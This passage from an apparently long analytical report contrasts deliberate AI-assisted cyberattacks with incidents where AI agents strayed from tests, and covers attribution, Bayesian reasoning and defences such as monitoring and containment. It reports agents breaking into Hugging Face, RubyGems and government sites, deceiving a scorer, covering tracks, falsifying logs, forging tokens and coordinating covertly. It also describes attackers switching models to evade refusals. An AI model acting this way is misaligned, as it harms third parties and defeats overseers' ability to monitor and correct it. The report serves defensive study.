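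One operator used two ARTEX systems to seek the certificates that developers use to sign iPhone apps. The systems spent about two weeks in October trying to break into ten services that distribute iPhone apps unofficially. The operator mainly asked which target was closest to being breached, according to Spider's Web's *Program sam szuka otwartych drzwi w internecie* (2026). The agents obtained more than 300 certificates with their passwords, but only three suited the operator's purpose. Check Point estimated that the AI models cost between $700 and $1,500.

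Another operator named 13 websites that trade in accounts for Chinese mobile games and told the agents to get the logins stored there. After about five days, the agents had more than 190,000 logins for one game. About 3.3% of a sample still worked, which suggests around 6,000 were usable.

A third operator wanted to steal cryptocurrency and gave the agents 292 targets. Over four days, the agents exchanged about 400,000 messages, reported 230 security findings and got into databases, but stole nothing. Some agents mistook an ordinary server reply for a successful theft. IT-Online reports that the operator gave no further prompts, but Spider's Web reports that he later allowed the agents to look for more victims by themselves.

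Check Point's evidence is unusually good because it includes both the attacker's orders and the agent's work. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, obtained similar evidence about a Chinese-speaking attacker who gave his agent orders through a messaging app. From a May 2026 session, Unit 42 recovered a single task from him and no later instructions. The agent first targeted a program used to build AI applications. When that failed, it noted that few such systems were online, compared ten families of software, and switched to a more widely used program. It then found three systems running vulnerable versions but couldn't get into any of them.

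Meanwhile, the same man attacked other targets by hand, stealing data from three organisations and running commands on 11 systems belonging to others. Unit 42 reasonably emphasises how narrowly the agent failed, but in this case the skilled person was still more dangerous than the agent.

Sysdig, a cloud-security company, makes the strongest claim about autonomy. In *JADEPUFFER*, Clark (2026) describes what he considers the first documented case of ransomware run from start to finish by a language model. The attacker got into one exposed server and attacked a separate company database. There the agent encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and several whole databases, and left a ransom note.

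Clark has good evidence that a model was carrying out the attack. The attack code was full of comments explaining why each step mattered, which people rarely write in code they will use only once. When a login failed, the agent found the cause and issued a working fix within 31 seconds. It also reacted sensibly to text the target presented.

Sysdig never saw the agent's instructions, so what the human did is unknown. The agent already had an administrator's password when it reached the database, and a person may have supplied it, since Sysdig did not see the agent steal it. "End-to-end" therefore fairly describes the part of the attack that Sysdig watched, but there is no evidence that the agent also chose the victim or made the preparations.

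The agent botched the extortion. It never saved or sent the encryption key, and Clark concludes that the victim couldn't have recovered the records even by paying. The payment address is an example used throughout Bitcoin's documentation, but it is also a live wallet. The model may have reproduced it from its training data, in which case any ransom would have gone to a stranger, but Clark can't rule out that the wallet belongs to the attacker.

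### Counting decisions instead of effort

Anthropic's percentage compares how much work people and software did. Who made each main decision is a better guide to how far a person directed an attack.

| Attack | Who picked the targets | Who approved the break-ins | Who decided what to take |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | People | People, before each escalation | The model sorted the data; people gave final approval |
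| PaperCut | A person set limits by country; software built the lists | A person, apparently for the campaign as a whole | Unclear |
| ARTEX, game accounts | A person named 13 sites | Nobody, after the first order | A person asked for logins |
| ARTEX, cryptocurrency | A person named 292 targets; accounts differ on later ones | Nobody, after the first order | A person asked for money |
| Unit 42's attacker, using his agent | The agent, within the task it had been given | Nobody, as far as the records show | Nothing taken |
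| JADEPUFFER | Unknown | Unknown | Apparently the agent, though its instructions are unknown |

In every case where investigators could read the instructions given to the agents, a person had set the aim. The first thing people stopped doing was approving each stage of the attack. An attacker can't approve each stage when agents enter 11 organisations in 26 seconds, and so must either approve the campaign in advance or give up most of the speed.

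### Faster attacks with familiar techniques

US officials think this speed is the main change. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert of 30 November, covers ARTEX and similar tools, including Cairn, PentAGI and HexStrike. CISA had responded to "numerous incidents" involving them at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. MeriTalk points out that CISA didn't say how many incidents there were or name any affected federal agency.

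According to CISA, the frameworks let attackers work faster, target more organisations and try more kinds of routes into each one, but they don't change attackers' techniques or the weaknesses they exploit. CISA therefore recommends familiar precautions such as prompt patching. This is official support for the practitioners' view that a defender faces one threat, although CISA was writing only about deliberate attackers.

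Clark found nothing novel in JADEPUFFER's techniques, and GTG-1002 relied overwhelmingly on freely available tools. In a later analysis, Anthropic gave the GTG-1002 campaign its maximum risk score of 100, although the group used only about as many techniques as medium-risk attackers. The group differed from those attackers in how it used an agent to link the techniques together.

The FBI reported in its 13 November notice on ARTEX that some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access, meaning an administrator's powers, in under three hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*. These were the fastest cases, and a typical intrusion may take much longer.

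According to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*, the FBI also said that ARTEX lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex attacks on many targets. The evidence for this is more mixed. Operators did get into systems after typing very little, but the cryptocurrency thief earned nothing. Turning access into money may still take skill, or at least an operator who notices when an agent reports a theft that didn't happen.

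Reports of an attack's results can also conflict. In October a group that Microsoft links to the Chinese state used ARTEX to attack customers of ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' computers. According to Infosecurity Magazine's summary of the FBI notice, the attackers gained access to more than 2,250 customer environments. In a later statement, quoted in News' *FBI warns hackers using AI-powered tool to automate cyberattacks worldwide* (2026), the FBI gave the same figure for environments where the attackers attempted to log in. The security firm Huntress identified at least 162 compromised environments, according to iAfrica.

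### What these attacks have that a control incident lacks

OpenAI's agents went into Hugging Face because a dataset there might have helped them pass a test. In the two deliberate attacks described here, the victims had something of value to the attacker that was unrelated to any exercise assigned to an agent. GTG-1002 chose organisations that a government would want to spy on. The attacker who used ARTEX against South Korean banks took personal data on about 67,000 people, and CrowdStrike, the security company that investigated, has "moderate confidence" that the motive was money, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns*.

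But some deliberate attackers don't pick victims for their value. Nearly half of the compromised PaperCut systems belonged to schools and other educational bodies, probably because they are the program's main customers. GreyNoise calls the targeting opportunistic. Such attacks may become more common as agents get cheaper. In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*, Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems argues that skilled attackers used to be scarce, so they concentrated on valuable targets, whereas agents can examine everybody closely. If he is right, a seemingly pointless choice of victim will be weaker evidence of an accident than it used to be.

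A plan for using what the agents obtain is a better sign of a deliberate attack. GTG-1002 appears to have passed its access on to other teams for longer-term spying. The ransom note in the JADEPUFFER case also shows a plan, even if the agent ruined it. Amazon found a campaign in which attackers used stolen keys to AI services to run models that searched for more keys, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*. An agent that strays from its task usually has no use for stolen data once the task is over. However, such plans may become visible only later, and nobody has yet found one in the PaperCut case, which was certainly an attack.

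Deliberate attackers can also switch models when one refuses to help. On one of the exposed ARTEX servers, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 triggered its safeguards, and the operator continued the attack with more permissive Chinese models, IT-Online reports. The attacker whom Unit 42 studied tried Western tools before relying on DeepSeek, a Chinese model. OpenAI confirmed to Unit 42 that its systems had refused some of his requests and had disabled an account it believes was his. The PaperCut attacker ran OpenAI's coding software with a DeepSeek model inside it, so the requests did not go to an OpenAI model that might have refused them.

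By contrast, an agent in a control incident normally runs on the model its operator chose. The operator can cut off the agent's access to that model, whereas an attacker who loses access to one model looks for another.

Finally, deliberate attackers worry about arrest. The PaperCut attacker's list of countries to avoid started with Russia and included most of its neighbours in Central Asia, presumably to give police there less reason to investigate. The attacker described by Unit 42 hid his connections to Western AI tools behind an intermediary, stopped conversations from being saved locally, and deleted files after use. GTG-1002 disguised its purpose from Anthropic.

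Help Net Security observes that the new frameworks currently give up stealth for speed, so a victim may well notice the burst of activity. The operators seem to worry more about being identified than about being noticed. Hiding alone doesn't prove that a person is in charge, since OpenAI's agents tried to deceive their scorer and Mythos 5 covered its tracks during AISI's test. A list of countries not to attack is stronger evidence of a person, because it makes sense only for someone the police could arrest.

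### Whether an agent has exceeded a criminal's orders

In principle, an attack can also include a control incident, if the agent exceeds limits that the criminal set. No documented case clearly shows this, although the PaperCut campaign comes close.

Cases in which agents break an attacker's rules don't become easier to find as the human role shrinks. A criminal who says only "steal money from these companies" leaves every method open, so the agents may do a great deal that he never imagined but have few limits to breach. In one ARTEX case described by IT-Online, agents found and carried out a supply-chain compromise by themselves. That was a significant step for software to take alone, but as far as anyone has reported, it served the operator's aim and broke none of his rules.

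JADEPUFFER is hard to interpret for a different reason. Destroying data beyond recovery seems to go against an extortionist's interests, because victims who learn that payment is useless won't pay. The agent may have gone further than its operator wanted, but it may equally have been incompetent, or the operator may not have cared whether victims got their data back. Only the operator's instructions to the agent could show which explanation is right.

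Unit 42 found the attacker because his own agent made a mistake. While carrying out his command, the agent started a file server in his home directory, which exposed his keys, target lists and session logs to the internet. He plainly didn't want this, but nothing suggests that the agent recognised the danger. The mistake was like that of a careless employee who shares the wrong folder.

The PaperCut attacker explicitly listed 28 countries to avoid, but by GreyNoise's country figures, 20 of the 440 compromised systems were in eight of those countries. These included nine in South Africa, where the attacker gained full control of one organisation's network, five in Brazil, and one each in China and Kazakhstan. GreyNoise calls this an example of "Agents Gone Wild", but says it is uncertain why the agents deviated.

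More ordinary explanations are possible. The attacker used a free database to look up each internet address's country, and such databases contain errors. The software also rebuilt the target list with results from a scanning service the next morning, about 12 hours after the exclusions first appeared, and may not have reapplied them. In either case, the agents would have attacked exactly the systems on their list, and the mistake would have been in how a person or an agent prepared it.

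The operator's files could show which explanation is right. If the final list the agents received included the 20 systems, the filter failed. If it didn't, the agents found those systems without being told to, and this would be the first documented control incident inside a criminal's own attack.

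## Whether a victim can tell which kind of intrusion it was

Investigators could read the PaperCut attacker's notes because the attacker had left them exposed. A victim usually has only its own logs, which record what an intruder did but seldom why. Attribution means working out which system acted, who ran it and whether anyone intended the intrusion, and answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. For example, a victim might prove that a certain developer's model broke in and still not know whether a criminal was using the model or it had gone outside the limits of a test.

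| Question | Evidence that helps | Who holds it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which system acted? | The pace and pattern of commands, the style of the code, records of the model's output | The victim has the commands and code; the developer has the output if it hosts the model | Different models write similar code, and outsiders have no samples from an unreleased model |
| Who ran it? | Internet addresses, network names, accounts, payments | The victim sees the addresses; cloud hosts know whose accounts they are | The owner of the account may be another victim |
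| Did anyone intend it? | The operator's instructions, the agent's written reasoning, any later use of the data | The operator, and often the developer | The operator can withhold or edit records |

### How Hugging Face learned who had broken in

Hugging Face cut off OpenAI's agents on 13 July 2026 and announced the break-in three days later. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) partly identifies the system responsible. According to the disclosure, an autonomous AI agent system ran the whole intrusion, taking many thousands of actions from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes. The system appeared to the company to be built on a harness for security research, which was close to the truth.

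To work this out, the company had language models sort more than 17,000 logged events, which took hours instead of days. It tried commercial models first, but their safeguards, which couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, blocked the requests. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, on its own machines.

Hugging Face did not know which model had broken in. It considered either a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or a downloadable model without safeguards, and didn't mention a developer's own test. Its notice refers throughout to an attacker, and the company reported the break-in to law enforcement. The notice also describes separating real damage from "decoy activity", which implies that somebody was trying to mislead the company, though some of the decoys may have been agents' failed experiments. Treating the intruder as hostile was still sensible,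 since the company had no reason yet to think otherwise.

OpenAI didn't know who was responsible either. OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. (The timeline in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), compiled from an OpenAI conference talk, dates this to 16 July.) On 19 July, agents set off an alarm at OpenAI by attacking the company's own systems. Staff investigated and found Hugging Face credentials in an outside storage account that agents had been using, and on 20 July they contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials cancelled.

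Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because its intruder had taken them. Its investigators had also found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's package store. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that its agents were probably involved, and told the public on 21 July. If agents hadn't also attacked OpenAI, it might have taken much longer to make the connection.

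The network name alone would not have shown who ran the agents, because a criminal who had taken over OpenAI's package store would have left the same trace. The other leads pointed to innocent people. The storage account belonged to somebody whose password had leaked. Modal could have named the customer whose open program the agents had taken over, but that customer was another victim. The matching credentials made the connection convincing, and the two companies had to compare their evidence to find the match.

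Hugging Face had even less evidence about intent. In a later reconstruction, it said the agents were trying to cheat on a test, but only "as far as we were able to infer" (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). On 30 July it also had to correct its account of third parties, because the creators of the ExploitGym test had played no part in running it at OpenAI (Dubach, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*).

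OpenAI held the best evidence about motive, the agents' transcripts, and, according to Redwood Research, shared them unredacted with the outside investigators. Even with the transcripts, OpenAI and METR disagreed about exactly what the agents were looking for.

### RubyGems and a four-month misreading

At RubyGems, a public registry of software packages for the Ruby programming language, people believed for four months that an accident was an attack. On 11 and 12 May 2026, somebody uploaded more than 2,000 packages, and the maintainers stopped new sign-ups for about four days. Maciej Mensfeld of the RubyGems security team announced "a major malicious attack". The security newsletter Risky Bulletin reported in *RubyGems disables sign-ups after attack on staff* that the attack had targeted the registry's engineers and staff.

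Many packages contained public pages from British local council websites. The security company Socket named the campaign GemStuffer, and The Hacker News wrote at the time that its goals were unclear. But *Malicious Ruby Gems Fuel GemStuffer Data Theft Campaign*, from the security company Hive Pro, describes "covert data theft operations against government infrastructure" carried out with "exceptional stealth". Yet hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names. OSV, a public database of malicious software, lists one of them, oaicx2721076, in *MAL-2026-8159* (2026), dated 7 July.

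On 11 September three researchers from the non-profit Nightingale Collective, Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx, attributed the flood to OpenAI's agents. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026), they had several kinds of evidence, some much stronger than others.

The names are the most obvious clue but one of the weakest, because anyone could have chosen them. Fifteen packages listed "oai" as their author, and one listed a Gmail address beginning with "openai". The researchers also judged that a language model had written the packages, but that rules out few possibilities.

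The similarity to an earlier case is stronger evidence. The researchers had already found that agents had taken over DseWiki, a little-used German website, as a message board, and OpenAI had confirmed that those agents were its own. The agents that uploaded packages to RubyGems in June fetched 49 of the same files as the wiki agents. Anyone trying to frame OpenAI would have had to copy that choice of files months before the researchers described it. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, also finds this similarity the most convincing evidence.

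But the 49 files connect only the June uploads to the wiki. The May packages, which made up the main flood, fetched different files of a similar kind, so the case for linking them to the wiki depended on shared methods. r.jina.ai, a web service that the wiki agents had used heavily, appeared in 1,397 of the packages. Many also mentioned example.com, but this adds almost no evidence because programmers everywhere use that address for testing. Before OpenAI replied, the researchers had a strong case for June and a good but less certain one for May.

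OpenAI then confirmed that its agents were responsible. According to its statement, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*, they had gone online through RubyGems to do "benign tasks" and collect public information. Engadget's *OpenAI agents hacked a software service before the Hugging Face incident* reports that OpenAI had asked them to fill in spreadsheets and write reports. The registry's documentation service automatically processes each new package, and the agents put instructions in their packages that made the service's servers fetch web pages for them.

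OpenAI's admission that its agents carried out the attack is strong evidence about who ran them, because a company has little reason to claim that falsely. Its statement that their tasks were benign deserves less weight, since the company has every reason to say so. The public council pages support that description of the tasks, but it doesn't cover the agents' attempt to steal other users' keys through a flaw that RubyGems discovered only in July.

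Ruby Central, the non-profit that runs the registry, says that attempt failed, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI, i suoi agenti dietro l’attacco a RubyGems di maggio*. TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure*, however, quotes the researchers as saying that the RubyGems team found no evidence of success but "we can't rule it out entirely".

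OpenAI has promised details when its investigation ends, and TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI conferma* reports that it and RubyGems are still comparing data. The researchers understood from people at RubyGems that OpenAI had never told RubyGems it was responsible. Willison points out that OpenAI either couldn't find the attack in its records or knew about it and said nothing. In both cases, a victim that waited for the developer to come forward would not have learned who was responsible.

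### Estimating the odds

A victim that can't tell whether an intrusion was an accident by an AI agent or deliberate misuse can still estimate the chance that it was an accident, usually with Bayes' rule. The victim starts with the odds of an accident before looking at the evidence, then multiplies them by how many times more likely each piece of evidence is if the intrusion was an accident than if it was deliberate.

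Logs that show commands arriving faster than anyone could type don't help a victim tell a control incident from a deliberate attack, because an agent works at that speed whether it has strayed from a test or is following a criminal's orders. If there are 19 deliberate attacks for every control incident, the odds that an intrusion is a control incident are 1 to 19, a probability of 5%, both before and after the victim sees those logs. Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* describes a deliberate attack on 10 May 2026 in which the attacker's AI agent helped take data from a company's database in under an hour.

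The victim then finds that the intruder copied the answers to an AI benchmark and demanded no ransom. Suppose that 30% of control incidents look like this, but only 1% of attacks. The evidence is then 30 times likelier in a control incident:

1/19 × 1 × 30 = 30/19, and 30 ÷ (30 + 19) ≈ 61%

An accident is now the more likely explanation, but there is still a 39% chance that the intrusion was deliberate. The victim would be unwise to relax, because a criminal could well have any keys that were stolen.

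The result also depends heavily on the starting odds. With 1 control incident to 99 attacks, the same evidence gives only a 23% probability of a control incident. The victim also can't count the stolen answers and the lack of a ransom demand as two independent clues. Whoever wants benchmark answers probably has little interest in a ransom, so multiplying a separate ratio for each would count much of the same evidence twice.

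A victim can often learn more from what an intruder took than from how they took it. In June 2026 somebody uploaded 14 packages to RubyGems that held the entire contents of a person's password manager, stolen through a malicious browser extension. Researchers at the security company Mend.io found the packages and explain in *RubyGems supply chain attack* that the thief was using the registry to store stolen data. OpenAI's agents had also put data there, but it was council calendars, which are far less useful to a thief than passwords.

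### An agent's own account of its reasons

Comments in an intruder's code give a victim poor evidence of intent. One RubyGems package contained the comment "malicious crawler/exfil for Southwark Jan 2026 docs", where "exfil" is short for exfiltration, the removal of data from a system. But Southwark is a London borough, and the documents were public. The model may have labelled the technique with the words that security writers use for it. Engadget also reports file names containing "hack" and "evil", which are equally poor evidence.

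Comments and notes can also make an attack look innocent. In a campaign described in VPN Central's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation*, the attacker repeatedly told the agents that they were doing an authorised security test. An agent that believed this could record that it had permission. In the accidental intrusion at Hugging Face, however, many of the agents noted that they did not have permission. Anyone who judged only by the agents' notes might therefore be wrong about which incident was deliberate.

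An agent has no information about who typed its instructions or what that person planned to do with the results, so its reasoning can at best show how it chose its steps. Asking the agent for its reasons afterwards is even less reliable, because it may simply produce a plausible explanation that fits the question. To learn what the operator intended, an investigator needs the original instructions, evidence of who wrote them, and a record of what the operator did as the agent strayed from its task.

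### Staged and false accidents

An attacker who wanted to look like a runaway agent could put a developer's initials in file names, copy some benchmark data and leave chatty comments in the code. A thief couldn't demand a ransom without giving up the disguise, so it suits spies and saboteurs better.

In the worked example, if attackers staged these clues often enough that 5% of attacks, instead of 1%, involved stolen benchmark answers and no ransom, that evidence would be only six times as likely in a control incident as in a deliberate attack. The probability of a control incident would then fall from 61% to 24%. Clues that an intruder can plant become weaker evidence as people learn to look for them. The match between Hugging Face's stolen credentials and files that OpenAI had found independently would be much harder to fake.

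An operator can also claim that a deliberate intrusion was an accident. The wholesaler's finance manager who ordered her agent into a supplier's server could later say that it had found the key and gone in by itself. If she gave the order in writing, a complete log would show that she was lying. If she typed only "get me those statements, whatever it takes", the log might support her story. Investigators would then have to look at what she did next. It would count against her if she used the other customers' prices in a negotiation, or let the agent go back after she had seen what it did.

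An operator's silence is hard to interpret. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI called the takeover of the German wiki a case of misalignment but did not say what it had known or when. OpenAI argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents. Months of silence make a company's later explanation less believable, but they don't suggest that anyone there ordered the break-in, because a company may keep quiet about an accident out of embarrassment.

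### Agent identity, logs and contact points

Three remedies would make attribution easier. One is a verifiable identity for agents, in the form of a digital signature on each request that names the operator. Website owners could then recognise agents that follow the rules, but intruders would rarely keep their signatures. OpenAI's agents used other people's credentials and sent some requests through a stranger's program and a public screenshot service.

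OpenAI reports that they also stole keys that it and Hugging Face used to sign access tokens, and forged tokens with them. A signature is therefore poor evidence if the agent, or another agent, could have reached the signing key. A missing signature wouldn't show that the intrusion was accidental or deliberate, because a criminal's agent would lack one too. Even a genuine signature would identify only the operator, who might have ordered the break-in or might not have expected it.

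Another remedy is to require operators to keep logs of instructions, actions and reasoning. Logs are the best source on intent, but only if agents can't alter them, and OpenAI's agents falsified some of their logs. An operator could lodge a digital fingerprint of each log with an outside body while the log is being written. That would reveal later changes, but not orders given by phone. Someone also has to read the logs. OpenAI confirmed the RubyGems attack from its own review, but only after outsiders had found it. A criminal who runs a downloadable model on his own machines can choose not to keep logs.

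The third remedy, a contact point at each developer, would probably have helped Hugging Face most. On the day they compared credentials, the companies realised they were investigating the same break-in. A victim could send the contact a list of stolen credentials and times, and the developer could search its records for them. But a victim that can't identify the model would have to ask every developer. If a search finds nothing, the attacker may have used a downloadable model, or the developer may have searched badly. Developers would also have to check who was asking, since an attacker could pose as a victim to learn what investigators know.

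The developer may not have the evidence either. In July AISI discovered from its own monitoring that an OpenAI model had misbehaved in one of its tests. A day later Irregular told OpenAI about another case. Companies that test other developers' models would therefore also need contact points.

### When the victim is a government

Attribution is hardest when an agent breaks into a government's systems, because neither spies nor an agent acting by accident would demand a ransom. In the worked example, the theft of benchmark answers raised the estimated probability of an accident from 5% to 61%. If an intruder copies a ministry's internal files and demands nothing, that might be about as likely in espionage as in an accident, so the estimate would stay at 5%. Officials who blamed another state would be reasoning correctly from the evidence they had, but they could still be wrong.

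OpenAI's agents have entered or probed several governments' websites. On 18 June, one of them took internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics from Australia's Medicare statistics portal, according to Infobae's *OpenAI confirma la salida de tres trabajadores* (2026). OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached individual medical records. The Australian government objected that the company took months to tell it about the incident. In the United States, agents visited pages of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, where OpenAI says they reached only public information. They also tried and failed to get into a website belonging to the Education Department's civil rights office.

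The United States, Britain and Australia are allies, and much of what the agents collected was public. The same traces in a rival's defence ministry would be far more dangerous. If the ministry traced them to an American company's network, the rival government might suspect that the company was working for US intelligence, or that US intelligence was hiding behind the company. Calling the intrusion an accident wouldn't dispel that suspicion, because a spy agency would do the same. The company's logs might be more convincing, but only if the government believed they were genuine and complete. It might also have to decide how to respond before it saw them. After its agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI took nine days to link the intrusion to them, and four months passed before anyone publicly linked the RubyGems flood to OpenAI.

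A company's actions after an accident may be more convincing than its statements. If it warns the government before anyone there has noticed the intrusion, explains how the agent got in, and lists every credential the agent took, it gives up access that a spy would want to keep. This wouldn't prove that the intrusion was an accident, since a spy who already had the files might give up the access too. OpenAI has been notifying affected organisations, including governments and universities, and giving them technical information, according to a statement reported in Cumhuriyet's *OpenAI, yapay zekanın güvenlik sınırlarını aşmasının ardından bilgilendiriyor*. Such information is most persuasive if it arrives before the victim has decided who was responsible.

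## Which defences work against which threat

Defenders usually find out too late whether a break-in is accidental or deliberate, so defences have to work before anyone knows. They can be built into the model through training, or put in place by the company that developed it, the organisation that runs the agent, or the potential victim. Some stop both accidents and attacks, but several work against only one of them.

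### Training the model

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but the model has to recognise the harm from what it can see. People who misuse a model usually disguise their purpose, as GTG-1002 did by posing as security testers, so refusals work better against careless attackers than against well-prepared ones.

In a control incident, the agent receives no harmful request that it could refuse. The wholesaler's agent was asked only to fetch some statements, and the harm came from a step it added itself. Avoiding such harm depends on whether training taught the agent to respect limits. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes several changes meant to teach this. The company is adding examples about unauthorised access and harm to third parties to the early training data. During reinforcement learning, the later stage in which rewards shape behaviour, it is making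 wider use of models that score conduct and discourage unsafe actions. It is also setting thresholds at which staff must step in during a training run.

Nobody outside OpenAI can yet say how well this works. GPT-6 Astra, which came out after the attack, still occasionally attacked forbidden targets in AISI's simulation, though much of its training may have predated the changes. In TechTarget's *What CISOs should take from the Hugging Face-OpenAI incident*, Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, warns companies not to mistake a model's built-in safety measures for enforcement, which he says comes from access control.

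To resist hijacking, an agent has to treat the text it reads as information, not as orders. OpenAI says it is training agents to withstand manipulation through unverified channels. This could protect against the hidden line in the fraudster's invoice, and could have helped on the July message board, where agents took orders from each other. It doesn't help when the operator is a criminal, because an agent that takes orders only from its operator will obey the criminal and ignore any instructions from the victim.

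### Screening by the developer

A developer that hosts its own model can inspect customers' requests and the model's output. Swiss IT Magazine's *OpenAI verschärft Sicherheitskonzept für eigene KI-Modelle* reports that in December 2025 OpenAI's systems looked for suspicious requests, then blocked them or passed them to a less capable model. OpenAI was also planning a "trusted access" programme to give security professionals tiered access to its models for defence. These measures had become more urgent because its models' success rate in capture-the-flag exercises had risen from 27% with GPT-5 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

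It's hard to tell how many attackers such measures stop. In several published cases, the attacker was refused by one model or lost an account, then carried on with another model. But published cases are a biased sample, because an attacker who gives up leaves no victim and nothing for investigators to report.

Each developer also sees only the requests that reach its own models. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) point out that attackers already divide their work among several models and platforms. In February 2026, researchers discovered a break-in at Mexican government bodies and water utilities. The attacker had used both Claude and OpenAI's models, so neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could have seen the whole attack from its own records. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose an exchange where AI developers and cloud providers would share signs of such attacks.

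Customer checks and account bans do nothing against control incidents, because the operator is a legitimate customer or the developer itself. Classifiers could help, but less than OpenAI implies. OpenAI found that its commercial classifiers would have flagged the July agents' output as unsafe. But those agents had been told to write working attacks, so a classifier that looks for hacking would have flagged their permitted work as well as the break-in. Such a classifier would be more useful for an accounting agent, which has no legitimate reason to hack anything.

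OpenAI's auto-review tool fits the July case better. A second model checks any action that needs extra permissions before the agent takes it, and can block the action or ask the user. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

When attackers hijack an AI agent, they act through the account of a customer who has done nothing wrong, so banning the account punishes the victim. In the s1ngularity attack of 2025, according to Mittelsteadt and colleagues, attackers hijacked their targets' AI agents and used them to manage the theft of data. A classifier has a better chance than a ban of stopping such an attack, because it can catch the harmful step regardless of who ordered it.

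### Containment by the operator

In October, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten practices, the first seven of which cover how operators should contain an agent and what they should do if containment fails.

Practice 1 covers technical controls. Under least privilege, an agent gets only the access its task requires. A network allowlist names the outside addresses the agent may contact and blocks all others. NIST, NSA and CISA also recommend using machines for a single task and restricting communication between agents, which would have made it much harder to pass messages through a shared package store. They tell operators to pay particular attention to any channel through which an agent could copy a model's weights or run a model without monitoring. Practice 2 deals with people and includes drills, criteria for judging an incident's severity, and outside auditors. Senior leaders should also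 accept the risk before a run starts.

Practices 3 and 4 cover monitoring. According to The National Law Review, operators should watch the model's reasoning, the harness, the host machine and the network. They should also plant "canaries", items that an agent can touch only if it has left its permitted area. The agencies want logs and monitors kept out of the agents' reach, and they warn that a model's output may contain an attack on the monitor that reads it.

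Practice 5 is to have people verify the key facts in the evidence and models from a different family cross-check them. This matters because, in METR's experience, GPT-5.6 Sol tended to side with the agents when it analysed an attack that copies of itself had joined. Practice 6 is to shut down the affected runs automatically, pause similar agents and cancel any credentials they obtained. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that shutdown policies should cover cases in which a monitor fails or someone tampers with it.

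Under practice 7, operators rebuild from clean copies and check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did. The check matters because a rebuilt system can fail again. When OpenAI restarted in July, agents reached the internet again less than 47 hours after the rebuilt package store came online, according to the company's own timeline.

OpenAI was not running its monitors for misaligned behaviour on the July test. The system that it described in October works in stages, so that the expensive checks run only on suspicious cases:

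1. Small classifiers look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity.
2. A reviewer model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools.
3. An investigating agent goes through the full history.
4. For sensitive work, software compares that history with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person.

OpenAI is still studying whether the small classifiers recognise unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the traffic they did not flag.

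The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that when OpenAI replayed the July events with these monitors running, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. The result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence because OpenAI ran the replay itself and built the monitors knowing what the July agents had done. RBC-Ukraine's *ИИ может взломать систему изнутри* reports that METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's safeguards for three weeks and found a number of vulnerabilities.

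An incident on 20 September gave a fairer test, because nobody had staged it. An agent in training was looking for biographical information, and its search tools returned too little. It reached a public chatbot through a network service that OpenAI had failed to close off, and sent the chatbot at least 20 queries. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But an automatic stop failed, and the run continued until someone ended it manually about two and a half hours after the first detection, according to Srugim's *OpenAI עצרה אימונים לאחר שסוכן AI 'ברח' מהמעבדה*.

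Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also failed to act on warning signs before the July attack. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. It has also built a central "Control Room" that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop command, as it explained in November. Somebody has to give that command, so the system won't help if people hesitate.

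OpenAI also changed its containment. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) commits the company to training its most advanced models with no live internet access. OpenAI confines them in sandboxes inside virtual machines (simulated computers that separate the agent from the real computer) and cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of its strongest models continually try to escape so that OpenAI can find gaps before an agent in training does.

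These measures require more computing power and have interrupted training. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August while it strengthened its research systems, and stopped training its most advanced models for 11 days after the September incident.

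The case for several layers is partly arithmetic. Suppose that three independent controls each stop 90% of attempts. A single attempt then gets past all three with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If 700 agents make one separate attempt each, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 50%

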